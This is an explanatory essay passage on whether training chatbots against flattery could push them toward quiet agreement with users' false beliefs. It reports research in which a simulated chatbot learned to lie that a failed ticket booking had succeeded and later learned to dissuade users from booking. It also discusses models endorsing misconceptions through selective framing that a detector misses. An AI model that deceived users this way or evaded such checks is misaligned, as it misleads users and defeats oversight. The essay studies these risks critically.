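The numbers are invented, but researchers have observed several of the conditions they depend on. Sun and Wang found that a chatbot that shifted towards the user's view lost trust when it also paid compliments and gained trust when its tone was neutral. Most students in Bo and colleagues' experiment didn't notice which chatbot was endorsing their misconceptions.

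Praise and agreement also seem to be separate behaviours in AI models. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) treats them as distinct, and *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) cites findings that they correspond to independent patterns of activity inside a model. Training could therefore reduce one without changing the other.

The nearest experimental evidence comes from another simulation by Williams and colleagues, in which a chatbot tried to book tickets for users with a tool that kept failing. Trained on users' ratings, the chatbot learned to lie that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying but learned to talk people out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

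This shows that when an obvious trick is blocked, training can produce a less obvious one. However, the users were simulated, the penalties came from a filter instead of the users, and the chatbot was hiding a failure, not flattering anyone.

Other results count against the conjecture. When Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained models to be colder, the models didn't endorse more errors to make up for the lost warmth. Anthropic's classifier checked whether Claude would push back and hold its position, as well as checking for excessive praise, and the new models still improved. Neither test reproduces the conditions in the conjecture, though, because users' ratings didn't decide what the models learned. The cold models imitated examples, and another copy of Claude graded Claude's answers.

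Training against quiet agreement is also harder than training against compliments. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a model endorses a false belief, which requires a way to detect the endorsement. They warn that a model can convey support through selective framing, which is hard to tell from neutrality, and that training may teach the model to endorse false beliefs in ways the detector misses. Similarly, users have more trouble detecting selective truths than inventions from Chandra and colleagues' simulated chatbot.

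No published study appears to have trained a model on ratings from real people who dislike praise and then measured how often the model agreed with them. The conjecture is plausible because researchers have observed most of its parts separately, but nobody has shown them working together in a chatbot that people use.
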